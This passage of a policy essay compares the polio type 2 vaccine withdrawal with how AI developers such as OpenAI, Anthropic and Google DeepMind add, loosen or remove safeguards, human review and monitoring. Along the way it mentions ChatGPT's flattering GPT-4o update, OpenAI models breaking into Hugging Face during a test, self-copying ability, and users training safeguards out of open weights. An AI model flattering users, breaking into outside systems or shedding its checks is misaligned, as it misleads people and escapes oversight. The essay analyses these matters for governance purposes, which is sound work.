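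Meanwhile, some countries are withdrawing the bivalent oral vaccine on their own. By December 2025, 123 countries still used it, and GPEI expects more to drop it if eradication keeps being delayed. In March 2025 SAGE endorsed a way of grading countries by risk to help them decide whether to stop. It had already advised that only low-risk countries with high coverage of inactivated vaccine should consider stopping. A year later it added an intermediate step, which lets some better-prepared countries cut the oral vaccine to two doses once they have given at least three doses of inactivated vaccine for a year. High-risk countries should keep all their oral doses.

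So the programme officially rejects a staged withdrawal, but a slow one is already under way. SAGE's approach is arguably better than the regional plan, because it sorts countries by how well they protect their children instead of by where they are. Waiting also changes the situation, because the longer the common date is postponed, the fewer countries will be left to withdraw together.

### When a competitor has no safeguard

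AI developers' safeguards also depend on what other developers do, and some developers have written this into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

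Under Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, what the company will do alone depends partly on what its competitors do. The reasoning, set out in an earlier version of the policy, was that if a rival had already passed a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic would add only a little to the risk by lowering its own safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

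The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Someone who wants help with an attack needs only one capable model that will give it. If four companies filter their models and a fifth offers an equally capable model without a filter, a determined attacker will use the fifth. The other four filters will mostly stop people who don't know about the unfiltered model or don't bother to switch.

This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies follow it in turn. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Half will look for any model that complies, and the other half will try only the one they normally use, with 100 of them at each of five companies. The first company to remove its filter lets 600 people through. Each of the others can then say, correctly, that removing its own would add only 100. If all four do so, they let through another 400 people, two-thirds as many as the first company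 did. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this decline but does not prevent it, because a safeguard can be slightly stronger than a very weak one and still be weak.

An AI developer that removes a safeguard can endanger people outside the company. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for a test when its models broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in the matter. With polio the risk ran the other way, because after the switch a country that kept using the old vaccine would have endangered its neighbours. An AI company that keeps its filter doesn't harm its competitors, though their products may look more convenient by comparison.

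This removes the main argument for acting simultaneously. Countries had to stop together so that none would be exposed to another's vaccine. If every AI company dropped its biology filter on the same day, nobody would be safer than if they did so one by one, and the public would lose the chance to see what happened after the first company dropped its filter. AI companies have reason to coordinate on keeping safeguards instead, because each filter is more useful when attackers can't switch to a model without one.

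### Removing the doctor and the driver

When a safeguard is a person who checks what an AI system does, a developer can remove the checks gradually. Suppose a health authority pilots an AI system that prescribes acne treatments to new patients. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then reviews only a weekly sample.

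The first stage protects patients, because the doctor can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. In the second stage the doctor can only discover a mistake and perhaps limit the damage. Both stages also produce evidence about how often the system goes wrong, but for rare mistakes there is very little of it:

| True rate of serious mistakes | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients |
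|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the pilot will probably reach its last stage without anyone seeing one. 500 patients without a mistake would show only that the rate is probably below about 0.6%. The table also assumes that the doctor recognises every mistake. A doctor reading a prescription can spot a wrong dose but can't foresee a bad reaction three weeks later.

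The weekly samples will not necessarily fill the gap. Suppose the system eventually treats 1,000 patients a week and makes one serious mistake a week, and a doctor checks 50 of the cases. The doctor would find a mistake about once every 20 weeks, by which time the system would have made about 20. Patients would report some of them, so the company might find out sooner.

Such a pilot can still be sensible if the system may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, because a rare mistake should then seldom do lasting harm. Like withdrawing a vaccine in the safest countries first, this restriction keeps the harm from an error low but also limits what anyone can learn from the absence of errors. For example, good results with acne creams would be poor evidence for letting the same system prescribe heart drugs.

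Robotaxi companies have already removed a human check in stages. At first, an employee called a safety driver sat at the wheel and took over when the software made a mistake. Later, the companies ran the cars without safety drivers. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began carrying the public this way in San Francisco in 2022. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A safety driver would very probably have kept the car stopped.

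Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without safety drivers by then. When it recalled its software, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of seeing one in 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%. Cruise could easily have driven the same distance again with safety drivers without finding this fault. Death rates take even more driving to measure. American drivers have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower rate.

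California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and the company took its driverless cars off the road everywhere. In 2024 it returned to a few cities with people at the wheel, until General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of the year. Waymo, its main competitor, continued without safety drivers and has since driven well over 100 million miles. That much driving can reveal much rarer faults, but Waymo could do it on that scale only by removing the safeguard first.

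Early stages are unlikely to reveal rare harms, but they can limit how many people suffer from one before somebody notices it. Suppose an AI system seriously harms one patient in 10,000, and it takes 30 days to recognise the problem. In that time the system would harm an average of 0.3 patients if it were used on 100 a day, and 30 if it were used on 10,000 a day. A developer that can't detect a harm quickly should expand slowly, even if the first few hundred cases went well. The polio programme withdrew the type 2 vaccine from 155 countries and territories in less than a month, and it took another five months to find the first of the lineages that had been spreading unnoticed.

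## What happened after the switch, and why it was not reversed

For two years the switch seemed to be working. Laboratories found type 2 outbreaks in only four countries (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria), and the cases in each stayed within a few areas. Molodecky and Sutter count the years after the switch from May to April, and their figures for the next five show how quickly this changed:

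| Year after the switch | Children paralysed in type 2 outbreaks | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (2018–19) | 84 | 7 |
| 4 (2019–20) | 544 | 21 |
| 5 (2020–21) | over 1,000 | 24 |
| 6 (2021–22) | 758 | 20 |
| 7 (2022–23) | 601 | 20 |

Before the switch, these outbreaks had paralysed fewer than 80 children a year, so even the third year did not look much worse than usual. By the spring of 2024 they had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and the virus had reached another ten countries without paralysing anyone there. Two-fifths of the children lived in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (727) or Nigeria (632). GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks, more than ten times the $170 million that SAGE's working group had expected to save by keeping to the date.

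### Cases and sewage samples since 2022

Cases have fallen since then, though not every year. The 2022 figures below come from WHO's *Polio Global update* (2025), and the later ones come from *Polio Global update* (2026).

| Type 2, vaccine-derived | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 11 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed children | 687 | 396 | 448 | 228 | 80 |
| Detections in sewage | 338 | 351 | 290 | 227 | 50 |

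Yemen had 187 of the 448 cases in 2024, which accounts for the rise that year.

The two rows measure different things. Germany had 17 detections in sewage in 2025 and no paralysed children. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 27 cases in the first part of 2026 and one detection in sewage. News reports sometimes combine the two measures, which produces a total that depends heavily on where laboratories take samples. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) gives 183 "cases" for WHO's African Region in 2026. WHO had counted only 102 children there with vaccine-derived polio of any type by mid-August, so the 183 probably includes sewage samples.

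The count for 2026 will rise, because reports arrive late. In late November 2025 WHO had counted 177 cases for that year, and by August 2026 its count for 2025 had risen to 228. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's count for 2026 doubled within six weeks, to 55 by 23 September, according to GPEI's *Polio this week* (2026). The country had seven cases in all of 2025. These additions alone take the world total for 2026 past 100, and it is too early to tell whether the final total will be lower than that for 2025.

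### How immunity ran out

In April 2016 most children had some gut immunity to type 2 poliovirus from the trivalent vaccine. Children born after the switch had almost none unless an outbreak campaign reached them.

Suppose that 90% of children under five resist infection on the day of the withdrawal and that no child born afterwards does. Each year the oldest fifth turn five and newborns take their place. The share that resists infection falls to 72% after one year, 54% after two, 36% after three and 18% after four.

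The formula R = R₀ × (1 − m) shows what this does to an outbreak. If one infected child would infect ten others in a group without immunity, R is 1 on the day of the withdrawal, 2.8 a year later and 4.6 after two years. A single infection would lead to about 170 infected children in the fifth round of transmission at an R of 2.8, and about 2,000 at 4.6.

Real populations can have more or less immunity than the illustration shows. Outbreak campaigns restore some immunity, but gut immunity also fades in children who have had the vaccine, and Molodecky and Sutter write that it fades fastest in tropical countries with poor sanitation. They estimate that over 80% of the cohort was susceptible when cases rose sharply between the third and fourth years. The illustration reaches that level after four years.

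Delay also made each campaign harder. To bring the share of resistant children back to 90%, a campaign would have to immunise 64% of susceptible children if held one year after the withdrawal, 78% after two years and 84% after three. Campaigns tend to miss the same children each time, such as those in remote villages or areas controlled by armed groups, so the last few per cent are much harder to reach than the first.

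### A stockpile for outbreaks that end

GPEI had stockpiled an emergency vaccine, mOPV2, for outbreaks. It originally planned to secure 750 million doses but decided in the two or three years before the switch that 519 million would be enough. The planners expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer in each year after that. Molodecky and Sutter find that this forecast was fairly accurate for outbreaks that began with the old trivalent vaccine. It failed because the planners assumed that health workers would stop each outbreak and did not account for new outbreaks that the emergency vaccine would start.

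The stockpile of 519 million doses would not last a large country long. In the year before the switch, Nigeria had used 296 million trivalent doses in its campaigns, equal to 57% of the stockpile. Only 100 million of the stockpiled doses were in vials, and GPEI soon had to pay manufacturers to fill more from bulk supplies. By the end of the third year, countries had used more than 200 million doses.

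Manufacturers had stopped making bulk vaccine because of containment rules meant to keep type 2 virus from escaping from factories and laboratories after eradication. These rules made sense for a virus that no longer existed anywhere else, but vaccine-derived type 2 was still spreading, and the rules cut off the supply of the main tool for stopping it.

GPEI made the stockpile last by running smaller campaigns. Its original guidelines called for at least five rounds of vaccination after an outbreak, each covering two million children or more, with injected vaccine added in the second round. By mid-2017 it had halved both the number of rounds and the number of children, and dropped the injected vaccine. Research supported fewer rounds, but GPEI reduced the area covered mostly because of the shortage, even though planners knew that campaigns would need to cover larger areas as immunity fell.

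The effect is clearest in the fourth year, when cases rose from 84 to 544 but countries used about 110 million doses, the same as the year before. Molodecky and Sutter sorted that year's detections by what had gone wrong. In 42% of them, the country had held at least two recent campaigns but had left out the province where the virus turned up. Another 26% came from provinces that had already had two campaigns, which suggests vaccinators had missed too many children there. Better vaccinators could have helped with the second problem, but the first required more vaccine or a different decision about where to use it.

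Supply recovered in the fifth year, when countries used more than 400 million doses. By then the virus was established in much of Africa.

### Fighting an outbreak with the vaccine that started it

An outbreak campaign releases live type 2 virus, which can start a new lineage if vaccinators miss many of the children.

Molodecky and Sutter count 26 type 2 lineages in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the eight years after the switch, and trace 22 to type 2 vaccine used in the country. Health workers stopped about 70% of the 26, but new ones kept starting. All 14 lineages in Nigeria also came from vaccine used there. Nigeria stopped 12 of them, but one of the other two, which laboratories date to July 2020, paralysed more than 760 children in 15 countries.

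Warnings about this danger also did some harm. GPEI justified the smaller campaigns to governments partly by the risk of seeding, and many governments concluded that they should avoid mOPV2. They preferred to wait for nOPV2, a safer vaccine that was on the way. In the fourth year, 44% of detections were in provinces that held no type 2 campaign within three months of the laboratory result reaching headquarters. When nOPV2 arrived in 2021, a shortage caused further delays.

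GPEI's *nOPV2 Factsheet* (2025) estimates that the new vaccine is about 80% less likely than its predecessor to start a new lineage. By May 2024, however, Molodecky and Sutter could trace at least 15 lineages in ten countries to nOPV2, with 94 children paralysed. GPEI put the number of doses at over 1.2 billion in 2024, or roughly one known lineage for every 80 million doses. If the older vaccine is five times as likely to start a lineage, the same number of its doses would have started about 75 lineages. Both figures are rough because laboratories often find a lineage only months after it starts and the risk depends on how many children a campaign misses.

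An 80% lower risk per dose also means that five times as many doses would start as many new lineages as before. Countries had used more than 2 billion doses of nOPV2 by November 2025. Vaccine shortages should no longer limit the size of campaigns. GPEI's *Polio News* (2026) reports that the Indian company Biological E gained WHO approval as a full manufacturer in February 2026 and should make 600 million doses a year, more than the 2016 stockpile.

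### Countries that stopped the virus

Syria found its outbreak in March 2017, during its civil war. The virus paralysed 74 children, but health workers had stopped it by September. Pakistan also stopped its first outbreak in 2017. Molodecky and Sutter give part of the credit to the original guidelines, which both countries followed closely, using many large rounds of oral vaccine as well as injections. Syria had two new polio cases in October 2026, but CIDRAP's *Syria reports 2 polio cases in Deir Ezzor governorate* identifies the virus as vaccine-derived type 1, so they are not a return of the old outbreak.

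Pakistan's second success, against the two-year outbreak that began in 2019, is more impressive than its first because so few children were immune by then. Unlike most African countries, Pakistan was still fighting wild type 1 virus, so it had the staff, maps and experience to run large campaigns. Nigeria found its last wild virus in 2016, and its ability to run campaigns declined as GPEI reduced preventive campaigns in countries without wild polio. COVID-19 lockdowns may also have helped Pakistan by keeping people at home.

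Egypt's two-year outbreak paralysed nobody, but the country did not respond especially well. It held four national campaigns, which Molodecky and Sutter say missed enough children to start new lineages of the virus. High coverage with the injected vaccine gave Egypt, unlike the Democratic Republic of the Congo, time to correct its mistakes before they harmed anyone.

Molodecky and Sutter argue that if Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had stopped their first outbreaks, people would now describe the switch very differently. Their country figures support this only in part. Pakistan, Afghanistan and Syria together had 584 cases, and nobody has traced those outbreaks to either African country. That total is more than the 318 cases worldwide in the six years before the switch.

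### Why the old vaccine did not come back

Governments could not simply order trivalent vaccine again, because manufacturers had stopped making its type 2 component and producing oral vaccine can take up to two years. Molodecky and Sutter say that GPEI had applied the containment rules too early and that this limited its ability to reverse the switch.

Returning to the old vaccine would have carried risks. Routine use would have been fairly safe in a country with good coverage. Where clinics reached only half of all infants, it would have released live type 2 virus among a growing number of unprotected children. Such a country would have needed several large vaccination campaigns first, and it had already failed to deliver those. A country that returned to the old vaccine would also have exposed neighbours that had not, although this objection weakened as more of them began using mOPV2.

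Trivalent vaccine returned on a small scale. Pakistan and Afghanistan used it in campaigns from late 2020, because wild type 1 and vaccine-derived type 2 were spreading in the same areas and one round could protect against both. GPEI still recommends considering it in such places. But these campaigns were a response to outbreaks, and routine immunization continued to use the bivalent vaccine.

Molodecky and Sutter now propose something closer to a reversal. They want the countries at highest risk to add nOPV2 to their routine schedules, for example at birth and at six, ten and fourteen weeks, before the world stops using the bivalent vaccine. Newborns there would again develop gut immunity to type 2, from a vaccine that is less likely to start an outbreak.

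The programme was also slow to consider changing course, because nobody had defined what would count as failure. GPEI had set up a team to monitor the risks of the withdrawal, but it had no schedule for judging the result and no number of cases that would require a decision. GPEI's leadership also changed during the critical period. GPEI commissioned the evaluation in August 2023, more than seven years after the switch.

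Molodecky and Sutter think that a formal review after two or three years could have led to corrections in time. That would have required reviewers to look beyond the case count, which was reassuring after two years and barely above the old level after three. The warning signs were that outbreaks in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had continued long after laboratories found them, every new birth cohort lacked gut immunity, and by the end of the third year countries had used about 40% of a stockpile that nobody was refilling. A rule to restart production if any outbreak lasted more than a year would probably have applied in 2018, when there were still few cases.

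### From "unqualified failure" to "failure"

The April 2024 draft of *Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine (tOPV) to bivalent* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) called the switch "an unqualified failure". The final version, dated September, dropped "unqualified". The draft also blamed the "inability or unwillingness" of GPEI's leaders to recognise the problem, while the final version mentions only inability. The final version also omits a remark that outbreak control was an emperor with no clothes. The main findings stayed the same, so the months of consultation softened the criticism of people more than the judgement of the switch.

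In *‘Unqualified failure’ in polio vaccine policy left thousands of kids paralyzed*, a *Science* report on the draft, Roberts quotes Kimberly Thompson, a modeller who had studied the timing of the switch. Thompson thought it was "about time" someone publicly called the switch a failure, and blamed errors of management and leadership.

GPEI replied that it accepted the findings about shortcomings before and after the switch, but did not use the word "failure". It defended the decision as based on the best evidence available at the time. It attributed what went wrong to shortages, weak campaigns, and immunity that was lower in some places than estimated. GPEI also said that cases had fallen by about 60% between the peak in 2020 and 2023, and were still falling in 2024. The 60% figure is fair, though 2023 still had about five times as many cases as a bad year before the switch. But WHO's later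 count for 2024 is higher than for 2023, largely because of Yemen.

The defence of the decision is only partly convincing. By 2015, researchers had found gaps in immunity in many high-risk areas, and SAGE went ahead knowing that some of its conditions were unmet. No one had yet detected the silent lineages, but even without knowing about them, the planners could have seen that some countries might struggle to stop an outbreak.

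Sutter had reached the opposite verdict a few years earlier. His article calling the switch a success relied on a study of stool and sewage samples from 112 countries in the first 15 months, which found that vaccine virus had disappeared quickly from most places. He concluded that this validated the decision, but he also warned that outbreaks in the Horn of Africa, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria were proving very hard to stop. The study showed that vaccine virus fades when nobody uses the vaccine, but it could not show what would happen to the few lineages that could keep spreading without the vaccine as the population lost immunity.

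Both evaluators had worked on the switch. Sutter was responsible for polio policy at WHO, including the withdrawal, and supervised the staff who supported SAGE's working group. Molodecky had estimated type 2 immunity for the programme. Two members of the board that reviewed their work, Walter Orenstein and Peter Figueroa, had served on the working group, and Figueroa chaired it in 2014 and 2015. The evaluation discloses all of this. Their involvement makes the verdict more credible, because they had little to gain from calling the switch a failure, but it is also a reason for caution about the explanation, in which the evaluators put most of the blame on the response to outbreaks after the switch rather than on the decision to go ahead. The response and the decision are hard to separate, because the decision was sound only if countries could stop outbreaks quickly.

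### What would have happened without the switch?

Molodecky and Sutter judge the switch by its aim, which was to end type 2 outbreaks. They compare it with eradication, where even a 99.9% reduction is not success. By that standard, the switch plainly failed. But the tenfold increase they report does not establish whether the switch left more children paralysed than keeping the old vaccine would have.

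Part of the increase is due to the later period being longer. The 318 earlier cases occurred over 76 months, or about 50 a year. The 3,300 later ones occurred over 96 months, or about 410 a year, so the annual rate was about eight times as high.

The comparison also leaves out the children whom the type 2 vaccine paralysed directly, and they were a large part of the reason for the switch. Estimates range from about 75 to 200 a year. Had everything continued as before, eight more years of trivalent vaccine would therefore have paralysed between 1,000 and 2,000 children:

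8 × (50 + 75) = 1,000

8 × (50 + 200) = 2,000

If direct paralysis was much rarer than these estimates suggest, say 24 cases a year, the total would be about 600.

The later figure also needs a small addition, because the emergency vaccine, mOPV2, itself paralyses some children. At WHO's rate of one case per 2.7 million doses, with 38% of cases due to type 2, some 700 million doses of mOPV2 would have caused about 100 cases. With these included, the switch left roughly two to three times as many children paralysed as the old vaccine would have, or nearly six times as many at the lowest estimate for the old vaccine.

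Outbreaks would probably have increased even with the trivalent vaccine. Countries were already cutting back the preventive campaigns that kept type 2 immunity high, and several lineages were spreading undetected before April 2016. The pandemic interrupted vaccination in 2020, and wars in Yemen, Ethiopia and Sudan would have damaged health services in any case. But to match the actual toll, outbreaks would have had to paralyse about 210 to 340 children a year, four to seven times the earlier average. That seems unlikely, though not impossible, while most children were still getting oral type 2 vaccine.

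Other changes would have made continued use of the old vaccine less harmful. Countries could have introduced the injected vaccine without giving up the trivalent drops, and a child who gets the injection first is much less likely to be paralyzed by the drops. GPEI could have fought outbreaks without rationing. After 2021, manufacturers might have been able to replace the old type 2 strain with the more stable one. The switch probably caused more paralysis than it prevented in its first eight years, though by a factor much smaller than ten.

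The comparison could still shift in the switch's favour. The 228 outbreak cases in 2025 are within the range of 125 to 250 a year that the old vaccine might have caused, so the yearly toll may already be no worse than without the switch. If type 2 virus disappeared altogether, the switch would avoid an estimated 125 to 250 cases a year. At the higher estimate, the excess up to 2024 was about 1,300 children and would take about five years to offset. At the lower estimate, it was 2,300 and would take about 18 years. Fewer cases in later years would not help the children already paralysed, and neither calculation includes the cost of the campaigns.

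### Putting an AI safeguard back

An AI developer can often restore a safeguard much faster than the polio programme could have restored a vaccine. If the developer ran a filter on its own servers and kept the software, it can switch the filter back on for every user within hours.

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their bad ideas. The company later said that new training signals, including one based on users' ratings, had weakened an older signal that kept flattery in check. Two days after completing the rollout, it changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had weakened this check by accident rather than retiring it deliberately, but the case shows how quickly a company can go back when it still has the old version and can replace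 the new one everywhere at once.

The fault was also unusually easy to see, because users were posting examples within days. Harm from removing a biology filter would be harder to notice, because someone who gets dangerous help will not complain about it. Suppose removing such a filter lets through one seriously dangerous answer a day. If the developer needs 90 days to notice, five days to decide and four hours to restore the filter, about 95 answers will get through. Cutting the last step from four hours to four minutes would make almost no difference, while noticing a month earlier would prevent about 30 of those answers. Restoring the filter also does nothing about the answers people already have. They can use them later or pass them on, much as a type 2 lineage kept spreading after the campaign that started it had ended.

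Some removals cannot be reversed. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, the developer can release a safer version but cannot make people delete the old one. Users with modest technical skill can often train the remaining safeguards out of their copy. Trivalent vaccine was easier to recall because inspectors could remove the vials from clinics.

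Some safeguards fall between these two cases because a company could restore them in principle but has stopped maintaining them. A filter built for last year's model may not work well on this year's, because the new model gives different answers and people try new tricks on it. If the team that kept the filter up to date has moved to other projects, the company has to find people, collect new examples of dangerous requests and test the updated filter before relying on it again. Human checks also become harder to restore. A hospital that has let an AI system prescribe without review for two years may no longer have doctors with time to check the prescriptions.

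A developer can avoid much of this by continuing to run a retired filter without letting it block anything. The filter records what it would have stopped, and staff review a sample to learn whether dangerous requests are becoming more common. This takes computing power and some staff time, and it requires the developer to keep examining users' conversations, which some customers will dislike. Running the filter would also keep it ready for use, as continued production would have done for the type 2 vaccine.

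## What AI developers' policies and laws say about lowering safeguards

The polio planners adopted their conditions for withdrawing the type 2 vaccine almost two years before the switch. Twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks in which they commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of some dangerous ability. They have written much less about when they may remove those safeguards.

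### Adding and removing safeguards in three frameworks

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic promises to keep its present protections or replace them with "equally or more robust measures", and the policy gives no condition for dropping them.

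The promise sounds permanent, but it appears in a table column that a footnote describes as an overview of commitments made elsewhere. The section on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains every three to six months how dangerous its models are, is looser. There, Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as the latest report describes them or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It also says it "should make a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. Under this wording, Anthropic could remove a filter if it judged that the risk would hardly rise, and it doesn't specify what evidence it would need to make that judgement.

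Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so if a safeguard is removed just after that date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months.

In September 2026, OpenAI judged under its April 2025 framework that a model called Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level and needed stronger safeguards as a result, so the framework's rules for adding protection were evidently still in use.

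The clearest rule for lowering safeguards applies when a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also stopped tracking persuasion. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The changes listed in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), such as stronger monitoring during development, all add protection.

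*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change, describes several ways in which Google DeepMind loosened its framework in September 2025. When deciding whether to deploy a model, DeepMind may now consider how much risk the model adds to that from competitors' models. It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell which body would approve a weaker safeguard. The next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten of the commitments Zhu traced and weakened six.

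The table compares these provisions with those for the polio switch.

| | Polio switch | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What allows removal | Five readiness criteria and six months without a persistent outbreak | No stated condition, but lasting changes should not significantly raise the risk | A competitor's comparable system without comparable safeguards | No removal condition among the provisions Zhu describes, but competitors' models may influence deployment |
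| Evidence required | A certificate that wild type 2 was extinct, and other conditions, some without numbers | Not specified | Confirmation of the competitor's release, and a judgement that overall risk would not meaningfully rise | A written safety argument, updated "if deemed necessary" |
| Who decides | SAGE, with the World Health Assembly's backing | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An "appropriate governance function" |
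| Who is told | All governments, about a year ahead | The board and an oversight trust after approval, and the public in the next Risk Report | The public | The public, when a new version appears |
| What is watched afterwards | Paralysed children and sewage, with no case count that would force a review | Attempts to get round the filters | Whether OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor | Use of the model after release, with no methods listed |

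Unlike the polio criteria, the three developers' provisions in the table do not depend on the threat having fallen. Developers have a reasonable excuse, because AI models keep getting more capable and a company that has crossed a threshold will rarely move back below it. But a safeguard can become unnecessary in other ways, such as when better tests show that a model is less useful to attackers than its developer feared. A company without agreed conditions for removing the safeguard would then have to invent them while customers were asking it to drop the safeguard. SAGE was in that position when inactivated vaccine ran short, having already told countries to treat the switch date as firm.

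Anthropic has much more complete rules for lowering a safeguard for a single customer than for removing it for everyone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how an organisation can get an exemption from some of the biology filters. Anthropic checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy in the past. It continues to monitor the customer and may switch the filters back on if it suspects misuse. A general removal would also need rules on who qualifies, what to monitor and how to restore the safeguard, but it is harder to judge because Anthropic cannot check the history of everyone who might use the model.

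### The precautionary safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had used before, although it had not established that the model needed them. It called these protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They consisted of filters, called classifiers, to block a narrow range of help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights.

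ASL-3 was meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it also wanted practice with the protections before a model definitely required them.

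Anthropic said at the time that it would continue testing Opus 4, and that if it concluded the model had not passed the threshold, it "may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections". This is a removal condition of a sort, based on the possibility that the safeguard was never needed. But Anthropic did not say which study would settle the matter, what result would be good enough or when it would decide.

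Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. It kept the protections and worked to improve them, and by July 2026 its policy was to maintain or strengthen them.

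The condition for removing the protections was much harder to meet than the condition for adding them, because Anthropic could add them when in doubt but had to resolve that doubt to remove them, which its tests could not do. New models made this harder still. If a laboratory trial takes a year and a developer releases a more capable model every four months, a reassuring result would apply to a model three generations old that few customers still use. The certification commission had an easier task, because the wild type 2 virus it was looking for in 2015 was the same kind that laboratories had stopped finding in 1999.

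Keeping ASL-3 was probably right, given that later models were more capable and Anthropic described the cost to the company as reasonable. The effect on users is less clear. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests and said it would track how often this happened. A better removal clause would have set a limit on wrongly blocked requests as well as a test for the danger. Exceeding that limit would have required Anthropic to reconsider the classifiers' design, even if it could never show that the model was harmless.

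### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic removed an important public commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy as version 3.0. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original version of this commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

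According to GovAI, the policy kept these elements through version 2.2. Zhu finds an earlier retreat in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced a general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put ASL-3 protections in place immediately. Both accounts are partly right, because version 2.2 still required a pause in training, but only when a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic had not yet implemented.

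In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Most of the strict requirements became recommendations to the industry. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, though it can still choose to pause in others.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and were more interested in growth and competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections needed at higher levels. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from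 national security agencies.

Anthropic came closest to arguing that the safeguard was too burdensome, and added that bearing the burden alone would achieve little. It argued that if a careful developer paused and others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It did not argue that the threat had gone, that another defence had replaced the promise, or that the promise had never been needed. Its argument about competition may be right, but it gives no reason to think that powerful models have become safer.

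The company had given different reasons for earlier changes:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its explanation | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | At the levels first considered, the ability would not call for ASL-3 | Never needed |
| October 2024 | Full assessments can be six months apart instead of three | Frequent deadlines left less time for thorough testing | Too burdensome |
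| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Misuse through the product is likelier than theft by a few employees | Never needed |
| February 2026 | Most strict requirements for future models become recommendations to the industry | One company may be unable to meet them alone | Too burdensome |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change about a week before it activated ASL-3. The argument for the change is plausible, since users who can bypass a filter are a danger even if nobody steals the model. But a company that narrows a standard just before having to meet it will struggle to prove that the approaching requirement did not influence its decision.

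In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic withdrew promises about future safeguards but left the ASL-3 filter running. It had defined few of the safeguards for higher levels, so it had little to switch off. In the 2013 polio plan's terms, it replaced prerequisites with targets, which it now publishes in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and describes them as "not hard commitments".

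Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause in the policy by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply. It said it rejected that option because it would defeat the purpose of the policy. SAGE set a similarly loose condition when it required a stockpile but no minimum size, which planners could easily meet. Admitting that a promise is unrealistic is better than keeping its wording but making it meaningless. Still, Anthropic made the promise for a time when pausing would require sacrifice, and withdrew it as that time approached.

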